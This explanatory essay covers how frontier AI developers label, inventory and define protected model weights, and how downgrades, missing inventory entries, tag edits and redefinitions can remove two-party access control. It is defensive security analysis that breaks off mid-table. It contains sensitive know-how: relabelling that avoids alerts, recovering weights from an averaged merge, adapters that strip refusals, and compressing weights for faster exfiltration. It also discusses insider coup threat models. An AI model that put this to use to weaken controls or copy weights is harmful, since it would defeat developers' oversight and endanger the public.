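# Reclassifying frontier AI models and weights so that strict access controls no longer apply

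## What is protected at a frontier AI developer, and how protection can be removed

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. These companies apply their strictest access rules to a fairly small set of assets, chiefly the weights of their strongest models. They use labels, lists and written definitions to determine which assets belong to that set. Reclassification is any change to a label, list entry or definition that alters which rules apply to an asset. Most reclassifications are routine, but some can give people access to a powerful model without their having to request it.

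### Weights, checkpoints and derivatives

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

A model's weights file contains almost everything that was expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the file avoids those costs but needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout that the numbers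 in the file fit into, but might be able to infer it from the file.

An account on the finished product gives much weaker access. A customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so the developer can watch the traffic, put classifiers around the model (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges) and close the account. A case in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows why that control matters. In April 2026 a tip from outside the company led Anthropic to a handful of contractors at firms that label data for it. They had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model, and used it to run models their work didn't require. For about two weeks the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological material.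 The incident was bad, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the path the same day, and nobody took any weights.

If the contractors had held a copy of the weights, there would have been no access to close, because a copy runs on the holder's own machines. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the holder can train the safety behaviour out of the model and use it at scale without any of the developer's safeguards. Those safeguards are often not in the weights file. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers around it. A developer also cannot recall a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

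Files other than the finished model also need protection. During training, a developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, partly so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A derivative is a model or file made from another model. Fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), compression (shrinking the file), merging (combining the weights of several models) and distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one) all produce derivatives. An asset's lineage is the record of which model, data and training steps it came from.

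Some of these related models are more dangerous than the public version, which may be the least dangerous of them all. Delaney and colleagues point to "helpful-only" variants, which developers make and use internally and which lack the public version's safety filters.

### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a strict access rule called two-party control, under which one person's access to an asset needs a second person's approval. The rule was one of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched when it published the report in May 2025. These safeguards were heavier than those for any of its earlier models.

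An employee who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone was not enough. The employee also had to justify the request, and a second person had to authorise it when it was made, even if the employee was already on a list of trusted staff. Permission expired automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the arrangement. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights, and the security team has less open access to monitor at any moment. This was one of more than a hundred controls. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying out such a large file would take a long time and somebody may notice. That limit does little to stop an employee from running a checkpoint on the company's own machines, since the weights never leave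 them. Under the version of Anthropic's policy from that same month, the standard's scope (the assets, people and threats it covers) excluded insiders who hold or can request access to systems that process weights.

The procedure requires the key, the justification and the second approver when an employee wants access to something the company classifies as "model weights". If the company classifies a file as something else, the rule for that category applies instead.

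### Access grants and reclassifications

More generally, a developer sorts its assets into protection classes, each with one set of access rules. A label is the recorded mark that places an asset in a class. An inventory lists the developer's protected assets and where each copy is stored. Both depend on a written definition of what belongs in each class.

An access grant permits a named person or process to use a particular asset under its existing access rules. A reclassification changes which rules apply to the asset for everyone at once, and it is a downgrade if the new rules are weaker.

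Suppose a developer has a model, Heron, and a class called "restricted weights", defined in its policy as every saved copy of Heron's weights. The class is subject to two-party control with an eight-hour limit. Most other things the research staff produce are "research files", which all 300 researchers can open at any time. Heron has forty checkpoints, the last of which became the product. Another, heron-31, dates from before the safety training, and an engineer, Dana, wants to work with it.

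With an access grant, Dana requests the file, a colleague approves, and she has access until the evening. The log records both their names and the reason for the request, and nobody else's access changes.

Suppose someone with permission to edit the records, possibly Dana herself, changes heron-31's label from "restricted weights" to "research file". Dana and the other 299 can then open it at any time without making an access request that a colleague could refuse.

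A model can also lose protection through a gap in the inventory. Suppose an operations team makes a second copy of heron-31 while moving Heron's files to a new storage cluster. Nobody enters the copy in the inventory, or somebody does and a colleague later deletes the entry as a duplicate. The original keeps the right label and access rule, but the copy gets the new cluster's default permissions, which are those for research files. RAND researchers point out that a thief can take the less secure copy however good the security is elsewhere, so they treat gathering all copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

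The policy team could also change the definition while tidying its wording, replacing "every saved copy of Heron's weights" with "the weights of Heron as customers use it". The file heron-31 would then no longer fit the definition, even though nobody had touched the file, its label or its inventory entry. Neither would the 38 other checkpoints from before the release version, so all 39 would become research files at the next clean-up of the labels.

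Effective access means who can in fact reach an asset once all rules and labels have had their effect. Dana's approved request gave it to one person for an afternoon. Relabelling, omission from the inventory and redefinition each give it to 300 people with no end date. (This assumes that the storage systems obey the labels, which depends on how the developer has built them.)

Relabelling, omission and redefinition differ in who can do them and what record they leave. Relabelling requires edit permission and leaves an entry in the change log, if the developer keeps one. Omission may require no permission, because someone only has to fail to list a file in the inventory, and an auditor who works from the inventory won't find that file. Redefinition requires authority over policy and leaves a visible document, but most readers will take the change for a matter of wording.

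A manager could open heron-31 to as many people as a downgrade would by putting all 300 researchers on its approved list. But the access records would then contain all 300 names, the log would keep running, and the permissions would expire. A downgrade can remove the log and the expiry along with the need for approval.

### Why insiders matter

Part of the worry about insiders is the traditional one that employees sometimes steal or break things. Delaney and colleagues argue that internal AI models make this worse, because a model is both valuable to steal and a tool that increases the damage a malicious employee can do.

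The less familiar worry is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Seizing power has always required many soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group with exclusive access to those systems could attempt a coup without their cooperation. Exclusive access to powerful capabilities is one of three risk factors in the report, along with AI workforces that are loyal to an institution's leaders and loyalties that someone has hidden inside a model.

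*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a later primer from Apollo Research, also counts individuals with privileged access among the possible plotters. It adds that governments can't see what developers run internally, which would help plotters act secretly and quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also warns about privileged or secret access. It estimates that if AI systems reach expert-level research ability at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors, so the warning also comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", in a passage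 quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

One premise is already true in a mild form, since insiders have stronger models than the public. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 in August 2026.

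The rest of the argument is conjecture, as its proponents mostly admit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before they become so generally, and that the spread of capabilities to many actors could preserve checks on power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario that assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish that catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

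The argument is also awkward to apply to downgrades, because it concerns access that only a few people have, and a downgrade gives access to more people. Access to Heron-31 went from one engineer to 300 researchers, but 299 of them don't know that anything has changed, and the person who changed the label does. A quiet downgrade lets that person use a strong model with no second approver and perhaps no log. The coup argument depends on this secrecy at least as much as on exclusivity, and so do plain theft and misuse, which require no assumptions about superhuman AI.

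### Ordinary reasons for a downgrade

Nearly all downgrades happen for other reasons. Models become less sensitive as the field advances, and some were never very sensitive. In September 2026 the Florida radio station WDBO carried Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards had therefore been lighter and aimed mostly at novices. In the extreme case, a developer publishes the weights, after which, as RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

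A developer may also downgrade a model that it first classified higher as a precaution. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and a security tier is the set of security measures that a model gets because of its assessed capabilities. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in the higher tier because it could not rule out that the model needed to be there, though it had not determined that it did. Its announcement said that Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model had not passed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it only works if developers can lower a classification later, because otherwise they will hesitate to raise one.

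Researchers need copies of models, including variants without filters, because testing a filtered model doesn't show what it would do without its filters. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview to measure how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Someone had to give the people who ran the trial access to that snapshot.

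Over-classification slows research and can weaken security. If every compressed test file needs a second approver, researchers wait, and approvers who see forty trivial requests a day stop reading requests, so they are likely to miss one that matters. The security and AI experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised to access weights. Some held that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

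RAND's own suggestion partly eases that dispute. Most uses of a model don't require reading the full weights, so a developer can give staff a narrow software interface that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy. A researcher who says she needs heron-31 moved to a weaker class may only need to send it prompts, which doesn't require reclassifying the file.

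## How labels and inventories decide who can reach the weights

When Dana tries to open heron-31, the storage system looks up the file's label and applies the matching rule, without anyone judging how dangerous the file is. Frontier developers publish little about how their own systems do this, but the general methods are decades old and well documented. Their shared weakness is that the software checks whether a person is allowed to open files with that label, but not whether the label is correct.

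### An access decision, step by step

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, describe the usual sequence. In Heron's case it would go roughly like this:

1. Dana, who has already logged in, asks the storage system to read heron-31.
2. The system looks up the file's label, which may sit inside the file or in a separate table that another application manages.
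3. It selects the rule for that label: two-party control with its time limit for "restricted weights", or simply membership of the research staff for "research file".
4. It compares the rule with the records on Dana and the time of the request, and allows or refuses the read.
5. It writes a log entry with her name, the file, the time and the result.

Relabelling heron-31 changes what the system finds at step 2, and every later step then works as its designers intended. The log shows an ordinary read of an ordinary research file. Any alert the security team has set for reads of "restricted weights" doesn't go off, because heron-31 no longer has that label. To find the relabelling, the team would have to check the record of label changes, which is often a different log that different people watch.

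Correcting the label doesn't fully undo the damage. Hu and colleagues note that a system may fetch labels in advance and cache them, so a correction can take time to reach every machine. Any copy someone made while heron-31 was labeled a research file also stays where they put it, with whatever label it received there.

The log also has to identify individual users. Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation can lose accountability if its systems decide access by label and job role without tying each decision to a user. If there are 300 research staff, an entry recording only that one of them read heron-31 doesn't show which one.

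### Mandatory access control and the Bell–LaPadula model

The problem of changing labels first came up in military computing. Discretionary access control lets a file's owner decide who may open it, while mandatory access control enforces the labels whatever the owner wants. Systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy have an even stricter aim, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*. They must enforce the restrictions regardless of what users or administrators do.

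The standard formal version of label-based access control is the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Len LaPadula developed in 1973 for the US military. Every file has a classification, such as Secret, and every person has a clearance. A person also has a current level, which can be lower than the clearance but not higher, so someone cleared for Top Secret might spend the morning working at Confidential.

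McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, gives the model's definition of a secure state. At any moment, the system holds a list of the accesses in progress, and the state is secure if every one of them meets these conditions:

- **Simple security property:** to read a file, a person needs clearance ≥ classification.
- **Star property:** to read a file, a person needs current level ≥ classification. To read and change it, the two must be equal. To add to it without reading it, current level ≤ classification.
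- **Discretionary property:** a separate table of permissions must also list that person, that file and that kind of access.

The star property is the clever one. A program that has read a Secret file could otherwise copy the contents into an Unclassified file, and then anybody could read them without breaking the simple security property. (The model exempts certain "trusted subjects" from this condition, since somebody has to be able to move material downwards.)

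Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every step leads from a secure state to another secure state, then the system is always in a secure state. The proof is a simple induction, and people took the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

McLean objected that the proof works for any definition of "secure state", including a bad one. He invented System Z to show what the model's definition allowed. When anyone requests any type of access to a file, System Z lowers every person and file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table and grants the request. Suppose Dana has clearance 1 and heron-31 has classification 3. Her read should fail because 1 is less than 3, but System Z sets both numbers to 0, and 0 ≥ 0 meets the condition. Every state the system passes through is secure by the model's definition, even though anyone can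 read any file.

An auditor of Heron's files could have the same problem. If she checks current access against the current labels after the relabelling, she will find no violations, because all of the access complies with the new labels. She would also need to know what the labels were before.

When McLean first circulated System Z in 1986, some people asked why anyone should care about such a silly system. Others argued that the model implicitly contained a tranquility principle, which forbids changes to the level of a file in use. McLean answered that the original definition didn't include the principle, that one of Bell and LaPadula's own rules violated it, and that a model that allowed no exceptions to it would be too restrictive to be practical. In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) replied that a critic of the model had confused a scientist's working abstraction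 with a "model" in the foundational sense, and had also made errors of reasoning. Bell may have been right about what the model was for, but an engineer who builds a system from the three properties still has to decide how to handle label changes, because the properties don't specify it.

Later accounts distinguish two versions of tranquility. Under strong tranquility, labels never change while the system runs. Under weak tranquility, they may change, but never in a way that breaks the security policy.

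Strong tranquility, which forbids changing labels while a system is running, would rule out relabelling heron-31, but a frontier developer probably couldn't work under it. The storage runs all the time, training produces new checkpoints, and a test result can make an existing label wrong. The developer couldn't then correct the label, even to raise it.

Weak tranquility is the realistic choice, but somebody still has to write down which downgrades are acceptable. UT Austin's lecture slides *Tranquility and BLP* describe it as a ban on label changes that violate the "spirit" of the policy, then ask whether an unrestricted command to lower a file's level would do so. It would, because users could get around every other rule by lowering the file's level. An unrestricted command to raise a level doesn't expose the file to new readers, though it can lock people out of their work, so a developer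 can reasonably treat the two directions differently.

It's easy to write that rule too narrowly. McLean proposed judging each step as well as each state. Under his test, a step that gives somebody access may not change any levels, and a step that changes a file's level may not change anybody's access. System Z fails because it does both at once. But the same change passes if someone lowers heron-31's level on Monday, when nobody has it open, and lets Dana read it on Tuesday. The test has no condition on who lowered the level or why, though some policies add such conditions, for example a second person's approval.

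### Attribute-based access control

Military classification levels run in a single order from low to high, with extra codewords for particular subjects, but a single company file might belong to the Heron project, contain customer data and fall under export law. Many organisations therefore use attribute-based access control, in which software grants or denies each request based on recorded facts about the person, the file and the circumstances.

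In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, Nancy Smith has the attributes "nurse practitioner" and "cardiology", a folder has the attribute "medical records of heart patients", and one rule lets all cardiology nurse practitioners view such folders. When the hospital hires another cardiology nurse practitioner, the new nurse can view the folder once given the same attributes as Smith, without anyone editing the rule or the folder.

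The guide counts it as a benefit that changing an attribute's value can change access from one request to the next. It is a benefit, but it also means that permission to edit an attribute can amount to permission to grant access. Suppose Heron's policy names 3 people who may approve access to restricted weights, and 25 storage administrators can edit labels. A security review that counts approvers will find 3 people, but if the two groups don't overlap, 28 people can open heron-31 to somebody else. Each of the 25 administrators can open it to the whole research staff by changing its label.

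Hu and colleagues describe cryptographic binding, which makes labels harder to tamper with. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, for each of a file's attributes and then signs the collection of hashes with a secret key. If somebody alters a label without the key, the signature no longer matches. This protects against an intruder or a careless script, but not against someone who holds the key legitimately and signs a new label.

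A developer can also record facts about the label, such as who set it, when, and how recently anyone checked it. Hu and colleagues call these metaattributes and say that an access rule may use them. The storage system could refuse to open a file if its label had been lowered in the past day and nobody had checked it since. That would delay Dana's Tuesday read and give a colleague time to notice the change.

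Somebody also has to translate the policy's wording into a rule that software can enforce, and the guide warns that ordinary language may be too ambiguous for this to be easy. A policy might cover "every saved copy of Heron's weights", but a storage system can't identify those copies from that description. An engineer might implement it as "every file in the folder heron/checkpoints", which is correct on the day she writes it. If the operations team later makes a copy on another cluster, the policy covers that copy but the software rule doesn't.

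### Who can edit the tags

Cloud companies offer attribute-based access control as a standard feature. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls the attributes tags. Customers can attach tags to resources, such as storage systems and virtual machines, and to the people and programs that use them. A typical rule allows an operation when the tag on the person or program matches the tag on the resource.

AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* is direct about the danger: because tags grant access, a customer has to protect them from unauthorised changes. A service control policy sets the maximum permissions for a group of cloud accounts, so a user inside one of those accounts can't exceed it whatever local permissions she has. The example policy blocks these changes:

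- Nobody may edit the tags of a resource that belongs to a different project from their own.
- Nobody may set a resource's project tag to any value except their own project's.
- Nobody without a project tag may edit tags at all.

An administrator role is exempt from all of them and can still do what System Z does, so the arrangement is weaker than mandatory access control in Cryptosmith's sense. But it reduces the number of people who can do this. In Heron's case, most of the 25 storage administrators would no longer be able to open restricted files by editing a tag, leaving only a short list of people for the review to cover.

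The policy also covers tags on people and on the roles that programs run under. This is sensible because Dana doesn't need to retag heron-31 if she can change her own tag to match. That change would be closer to an access grant than a reclassification, since it affects one person, but it would still skip the approval.

The example policy covers the tagging commands of only four services (virtual machines, user identities, databases and a shared file system). A developer who copies it but keeps checkpoints in another service would leave those checkpoints' tags unprotected unless they added that service's commands. The policy applies only to accounts in the group to which an administrator attaches it, and it doesn't require anyone to tag a resource when they create it.

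The treatment of untagged resources matters most here. Under the example policy, a person with a project tag may tag an untagged resource, provided that they use their own project's value. This is convenient for ordinary cloud work, since the team that finds a stray machine can claim it. But it also means that anyone with a project tag and general permission to edit tags can put a stray, untagged copy of heron-31 in their own project without overwriting an existing label.

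Protecting the tags on one resource may not protect the tags on resources made from it. AWS's *Control access to tags* notes that if a customer forbids users to edit the tags on a group of virtual machines that the cloud starts automatically, users may still be able to edit the tags on the individual machines after they start. Similarly, users could be able to change the labels on copies of a developer's checkpoints even if the labels on the originals are well protected.

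Some organisations barely use tags on individual files. They keep restricted weights in one cloud account or project and research files in another, and each account's permissions determine who can reach the files in it. This is simpler and leaves fewer labels to get wrong. But moving a file to another account then reclassifies it, and moving an account out of the group that a strict policy covers reclassifies everything in that account. An engineer who copies heron-31 into the research account to save time has downgraded the copy without editing a tag, and may not have thought of it as a security decision.

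### What an inventory is for

A label controls access to a copy of the weights that the system is already handling, but a developer needs an inventory to find out how many copies exist. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, treats labelling and inventory as separate tasks. US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, and many companies use it voluntarily.

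Control RA-2 requires an organisation to categorise a system and its information by how much harm a compromise would cause, record the decision with its reasons, and have a senior official approve it. Control CM-8 requires an accurate, complete and regularly updated inventory of system components. Control AC-16 requires the organisation to keep attributes such as labels attached to the information, define which values they may take, and audit changes to them.

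NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. All three include RA-2 and CM-8 but not AC-16, so an organisation can adopt even the high baseline without the control that requires it to audit label changes. A senior official would have approved the original categorisation, but the organisation might have no record of later changes to the label.

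CM-8 also needs some care when the component is a model, because the control was designed for hardware and software. Its rule against counting the same component twice works well for servers, but it gives a colleague a reason to delete the inventory entry for the second copy of heron-31's weights, which still needs its own protection. A separate control, CM-12, is closer to what a developer needs, since it covers where particular information is stored and who can access it there.

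The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for signatories to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store unreleased model parameters (the Code's term for weights). A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The registry requirement covers only where weights are stored, so a developer could list every location correctly and still mislabel half of the files.

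All of this is easier with fewer copies of the weights. RAND's advice to gather weights on a small number of monitored systems is partly a way to keep the inventory short enough to check. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's summary of the RAND report, lists unmonitored extra copies among the ways to bypass a developer's main security system. It groups them with badly configured security policies, which seems right because both usually result from ordinary mistakes.

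Weights are easier to label and inventory than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can, in principle, inventory every file that contains Heron, but not everything that 300 researchers remember.

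A developer cannot fully centralise its weights. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, and RAND acknowledges that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. A company that serves the model from several data centres needs weights in each, and researchers need copies near the machines they use. Keeping weights on "a few monitored systems" is realistic for the finished model but harder for the forty checkpoints, especially in the middle of a project.

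### Four copies under two default rules

Somebody will eventually copy the weights and forget to label the copy. Who can access that copy depends on the default. A default-open rule allows access unless a label forbids it. AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags* gives an example in which users can shut down any virtual machine except those tagged "production". If somebody forgets to tag a production machine, those users can shut it down too. A default-restricted rule would refuse access to the unlabeled copy, because it requires a label that permits access.

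Suppose there are now four copies of heron-31. The original has the right label and is listed in the inventory. The backup has the right label, but nobody entered it in the inventory. The migration copy lost its label when the operations team moved it to the new cluster. The test copy is labeled "research file" because a researcher's script puts that label on everything it saves.

| Copy | Label | In the inventory? | Default-open rule | Default-restricted rule |
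|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Restricted weights | Yes | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Backup | Restricted weights | No | Needs approval, but auditors miss it | Needs approval, but auditors miss it |
| Migration copy | None | No | Open to 300 researchers | Closed until somebody labels it |
| Test copy | Research file | No | Open to 300 researchers | Open to 300 researchers |

The default changes the outcome for one of the four copies. That copy is important because a missing label is an easy mistake to make, and people tend to notice it under the default-restricted rule. A researcher who can't open the migration copy complains, and somebody fixes the label. Under the default-open rule, everything works, so nobody has a reason to complain.

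Neither rule helps with the test copy, because its label is valid but wrong. The backup is safe only if the storage system reads labels from the files themselves. If the system looks them up in the inventory, it treats any file missing from the inventory as unlabeled, and the backup is handled the same way as the migration copy.

RAND suggests that a developer might apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet, which is close to a default-restricted rule for whole models. The same rule would be more burdensome for individual files. Research staff create thousands of files a day, nearly all of them harmless, and locking each one until somebody labels it would infuriate them.

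A developer can instead block anyone from creating a file without a label. AWS describes how customers can block the creation of resources that lack a required tag and stop users from deleting tags afterwards. This prevents unlabelled files, but some files will be mislabelled instead, because a busy person who has to choose a label will choose the one that causes the least trouble, and will soon write a script that chooses it automatically. The test copy described earlier got its label this way. A developer could probably avoid most of the annoyance of restricting files by default by doing so only for files that are likely to contain weights, such as very large files and those in the output folders of training jobs.

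### Finding copies that the inventory lacks

An inventory can't show what it omits, so someone has to compare it with other evidence. Several practical sources of evidence are available for weights, and each misses something different.

One is a scan of storage for files that look like weights. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copies easier to monitor, and weights usually come in a few recognisable file formats. A scan by size and format will find a full copy of Heron in an unexpected place, but it will also find video collections and training data. It can miss a model that the software has stored as many medium-sized pieces, unless it adds up the file sizes in each folder, and it will miss small derivatives such as adapters. Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a file that holds only the changes to the original model and may be a tiny fraction of its size. Whether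 an adapter needs Heron's label depends on how the developer defines the class.

Hashes can identify a copy with near certainty. If an unknown file's hash matches the one on record for heron-31, the file is heron-31, whatever its name or label. But changing one bit gives a completely different hash, so a copy that somebody has compressed, fine-tuned or converted to another format won't match. Hashing is also slow at this scale. Reading forty checkpoints of 2 terabytes each takes about 22 hours at one gigabyte per second, so it's easier to compute each hash when the training job first saves the file.

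A developer can also check the inventory against job records. The software that schedules work on its computers records which training jobs ran and, if configured to, which files they saved. If the records show forty checkpoints and the inventory lists thirty-nine, one is missing. This check can find derivatives that hashes miss, because a fine-tuning job leaves a record of the model it started from. It can't find a copy that somebody made later with an ordinary file command, or the output of a job that ran outside the scheduler.

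In practice a developer would use scans, hashes and job records together. Say Heron's inventory lists forty checkpoints, and a scan finds forty-four large collections of files. Forty are where the inventory places them. A hash identifies one of the other four as the migration copy of heron-31, a job record shows that another is a fine-tuned version, and a third is a video dataset. The last matches no hash or job record, so a member of the security team has to ask its owner, who explains that it's a compressed copy of heron-31 she made for a quick test and forgot about.

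No method can find copies in places it doesn't reach. The scanner needs permission to look at every cluster, and it will miss a contractor's account or a disk in a drawer unless somebody has connected them to the scan. This broad access also creates a new risk, because an account that can read every file in the company is a valuable target for attackers. A scan by size needs only file names and sizes, so its account shouldn't be able to read contents. Hashing does need the contents, which is another reason to hash each file when it is saved.

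Checking the storage against the inventory wouldn't reveal that heron-31 had been relabelled, because the file is in its listed location, its hash is correct and a job record accounts for it. The inventory may also list it as a "research file", matching its new label. To find the change, somebody has to compare today's labels with a copy of last month's, kept where the people who edit labels can't reach it.

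## Which copies and derivatives of a model count as protected

Comparing old and new labels would show that somebody had relabelled heron-31, but not which label was right. That depends on how the developer defines the protected class. The hard cases are files that are clearly related to Heron but differ from the model customers use, and a busy research team produces many of them.

Suppose Heron has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

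### What each kind of derivative keeps

An intermediate checkpoint keeps whatever the model had learned by the time the training software saved it. The usual reasons for treating it as a lesser asset (it's unfinished, scores worse than the final version and will never be a product) are weaker than they sound, even for early checkpoints. If the software saved Heron's forty checkpoints at even intervals, the first had already received 3 × 10²⁴ operations of training. That is thirty times the 10²³ operations that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Heron-31 had received 9.3 × 10²⁵, over three quarters of the total. It also lacks the safety training, which a thief would count as an advantage.

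Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Heron takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software takes a small group of parameters, picks a scale for the group and rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.3417 becomes 0.3. The compressed model still has all trillion parameters, stored less precisely, and how much ability it loses depends on the method and the task.

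A thief might prefer the compressed copy, even though someone could reasonably call it a degraded test copy. The full model needs 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, while the compressed copy needs 7, which fit in one eight-chip server. If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, the full file takes 2.3 days to transfer and the compressed one takes 14 hours.

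A fine-tune normally has as many parameters as its parent, with slightly different values. A version of Heron trained to sort customer complaints may fail at every other task, but it probably still has Heron's underlying abilities. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, explains that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Harmful fine-tuning can undo that training quickly, sometimes with only dozens of examples. Even "unlearning", which tries to remove particular dangerous knowledge, may be reversible with a small dataset.

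Versions without refusal training therefore need at least as much protection as the public model, since a thief would not have to fine-tune the refusals away. But that fine-tuning is easy, so a developer gains little by closely guarding the helpful-only version if 300 researchers can copy and fine-tune the public model.

An adapter stores a fine-tune as a separate set of changes. For example, one matrix (a rectangular grid of parameters) in Heron has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million parameters. The common method leaves this matrix, W, unchanged and trains two thin ones, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, where 16 is the adapter's rank. The model then runs with W + BA in place of W. The thin matrices have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters, about 0.4% of the original number. At the same proportion, an adapter for the whole model takes about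 8 gigabytes, and someone could copy it out in 13 minutes without exceeding the limit of 10 megabytes per second.

Many people who can't copy Heron may still be able to run it. If they use an internal service that accepts adapters, an adapter that removes refusals gives all of them a helpful-only model without anyone touching the protected weights. Someone could easily mislabel that adapter as a research file, because it contains none of Heron's own parameters and does nothing by itself.

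The simplest way to merge models of the same shape is to average their parameters. If a researcher averages Heron (H) with a published model (P), anyone with the merged model (M), the published model and the recipe can recover Heron to within rounding error, even though the researcher may feel that M is neither one. Since M = ½(H + P), H = 2M − P. For example, a parameter of 0.30 in Heron and 0.10 in the published model becomes 0.20 in the merged model, and 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30.

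In distillation, the developer has the parent model, or teacher, respond to many prompts and trains a second model, the student, to respond the same way. The student contains none of the parent's parameters and can be much smaller. A student with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 2% of Heron's size.

Of all these derivatives, the case for treating a model as a different asset is strongest for a distilled student, which has different parameters, perhaps a different architecture, and possibly a much narrower range of abilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. However, it classes this use of distillation as exploratory and considers it unclear how well the method stops someone from reconstructing the missing capabilities. What a student learns also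 depends on which prompts its developers chose, so two students of the same size from the same teacher could need different labels.

Software often splits a large model's weights into many files. If Heron is in 400 pieces of 5 gigabytes each, 400 separate proposals to move one piece to a weaker class would together move the whole model, even though each proposal sounds harmless because one piece is useless on its own. Holding back a few pieces may not be enough, since someone with plenty of computing power could try to train replacements. A sensible decision about one piece depends on how many others the same people can already access, which the label on a single file doesn't record.

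### Three definitions and nine files

A developer could use lineage to define what it protects, covering any file made from Heron's weights and any model trained on its outputs. It could use size or compute, covering, for example, any file over a terabyte or any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Or it could use measured capability, covering any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities.

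The table applies these definitions to the derivatives above and to a tiny spelling checker trained on text that Heron generated. Under the compute rule, the operations used to train a model also count toward the totals for its copies and fine-tunes.

| File | Lineage | Size (over 1 TB) | Compute (over 10²⁶) | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron-31, 2 TB | Covered | Covered | Missed, at 0.93 × 10²⁶ | Covered if somebody tests it |
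| 4-bit copy, 0.5 TB | Covered | Missed | Covered | Probably covered |
| Fine-tune without refusals, 2 TB | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if somebody tests it |
| Complaint sorter, 2 TB | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably missed |
| Adapter, 8 GB | Covered | Missed | Unclear | Missed, as it can't run alone |
| Average of Heron and a published model, 2 TB | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on the result |
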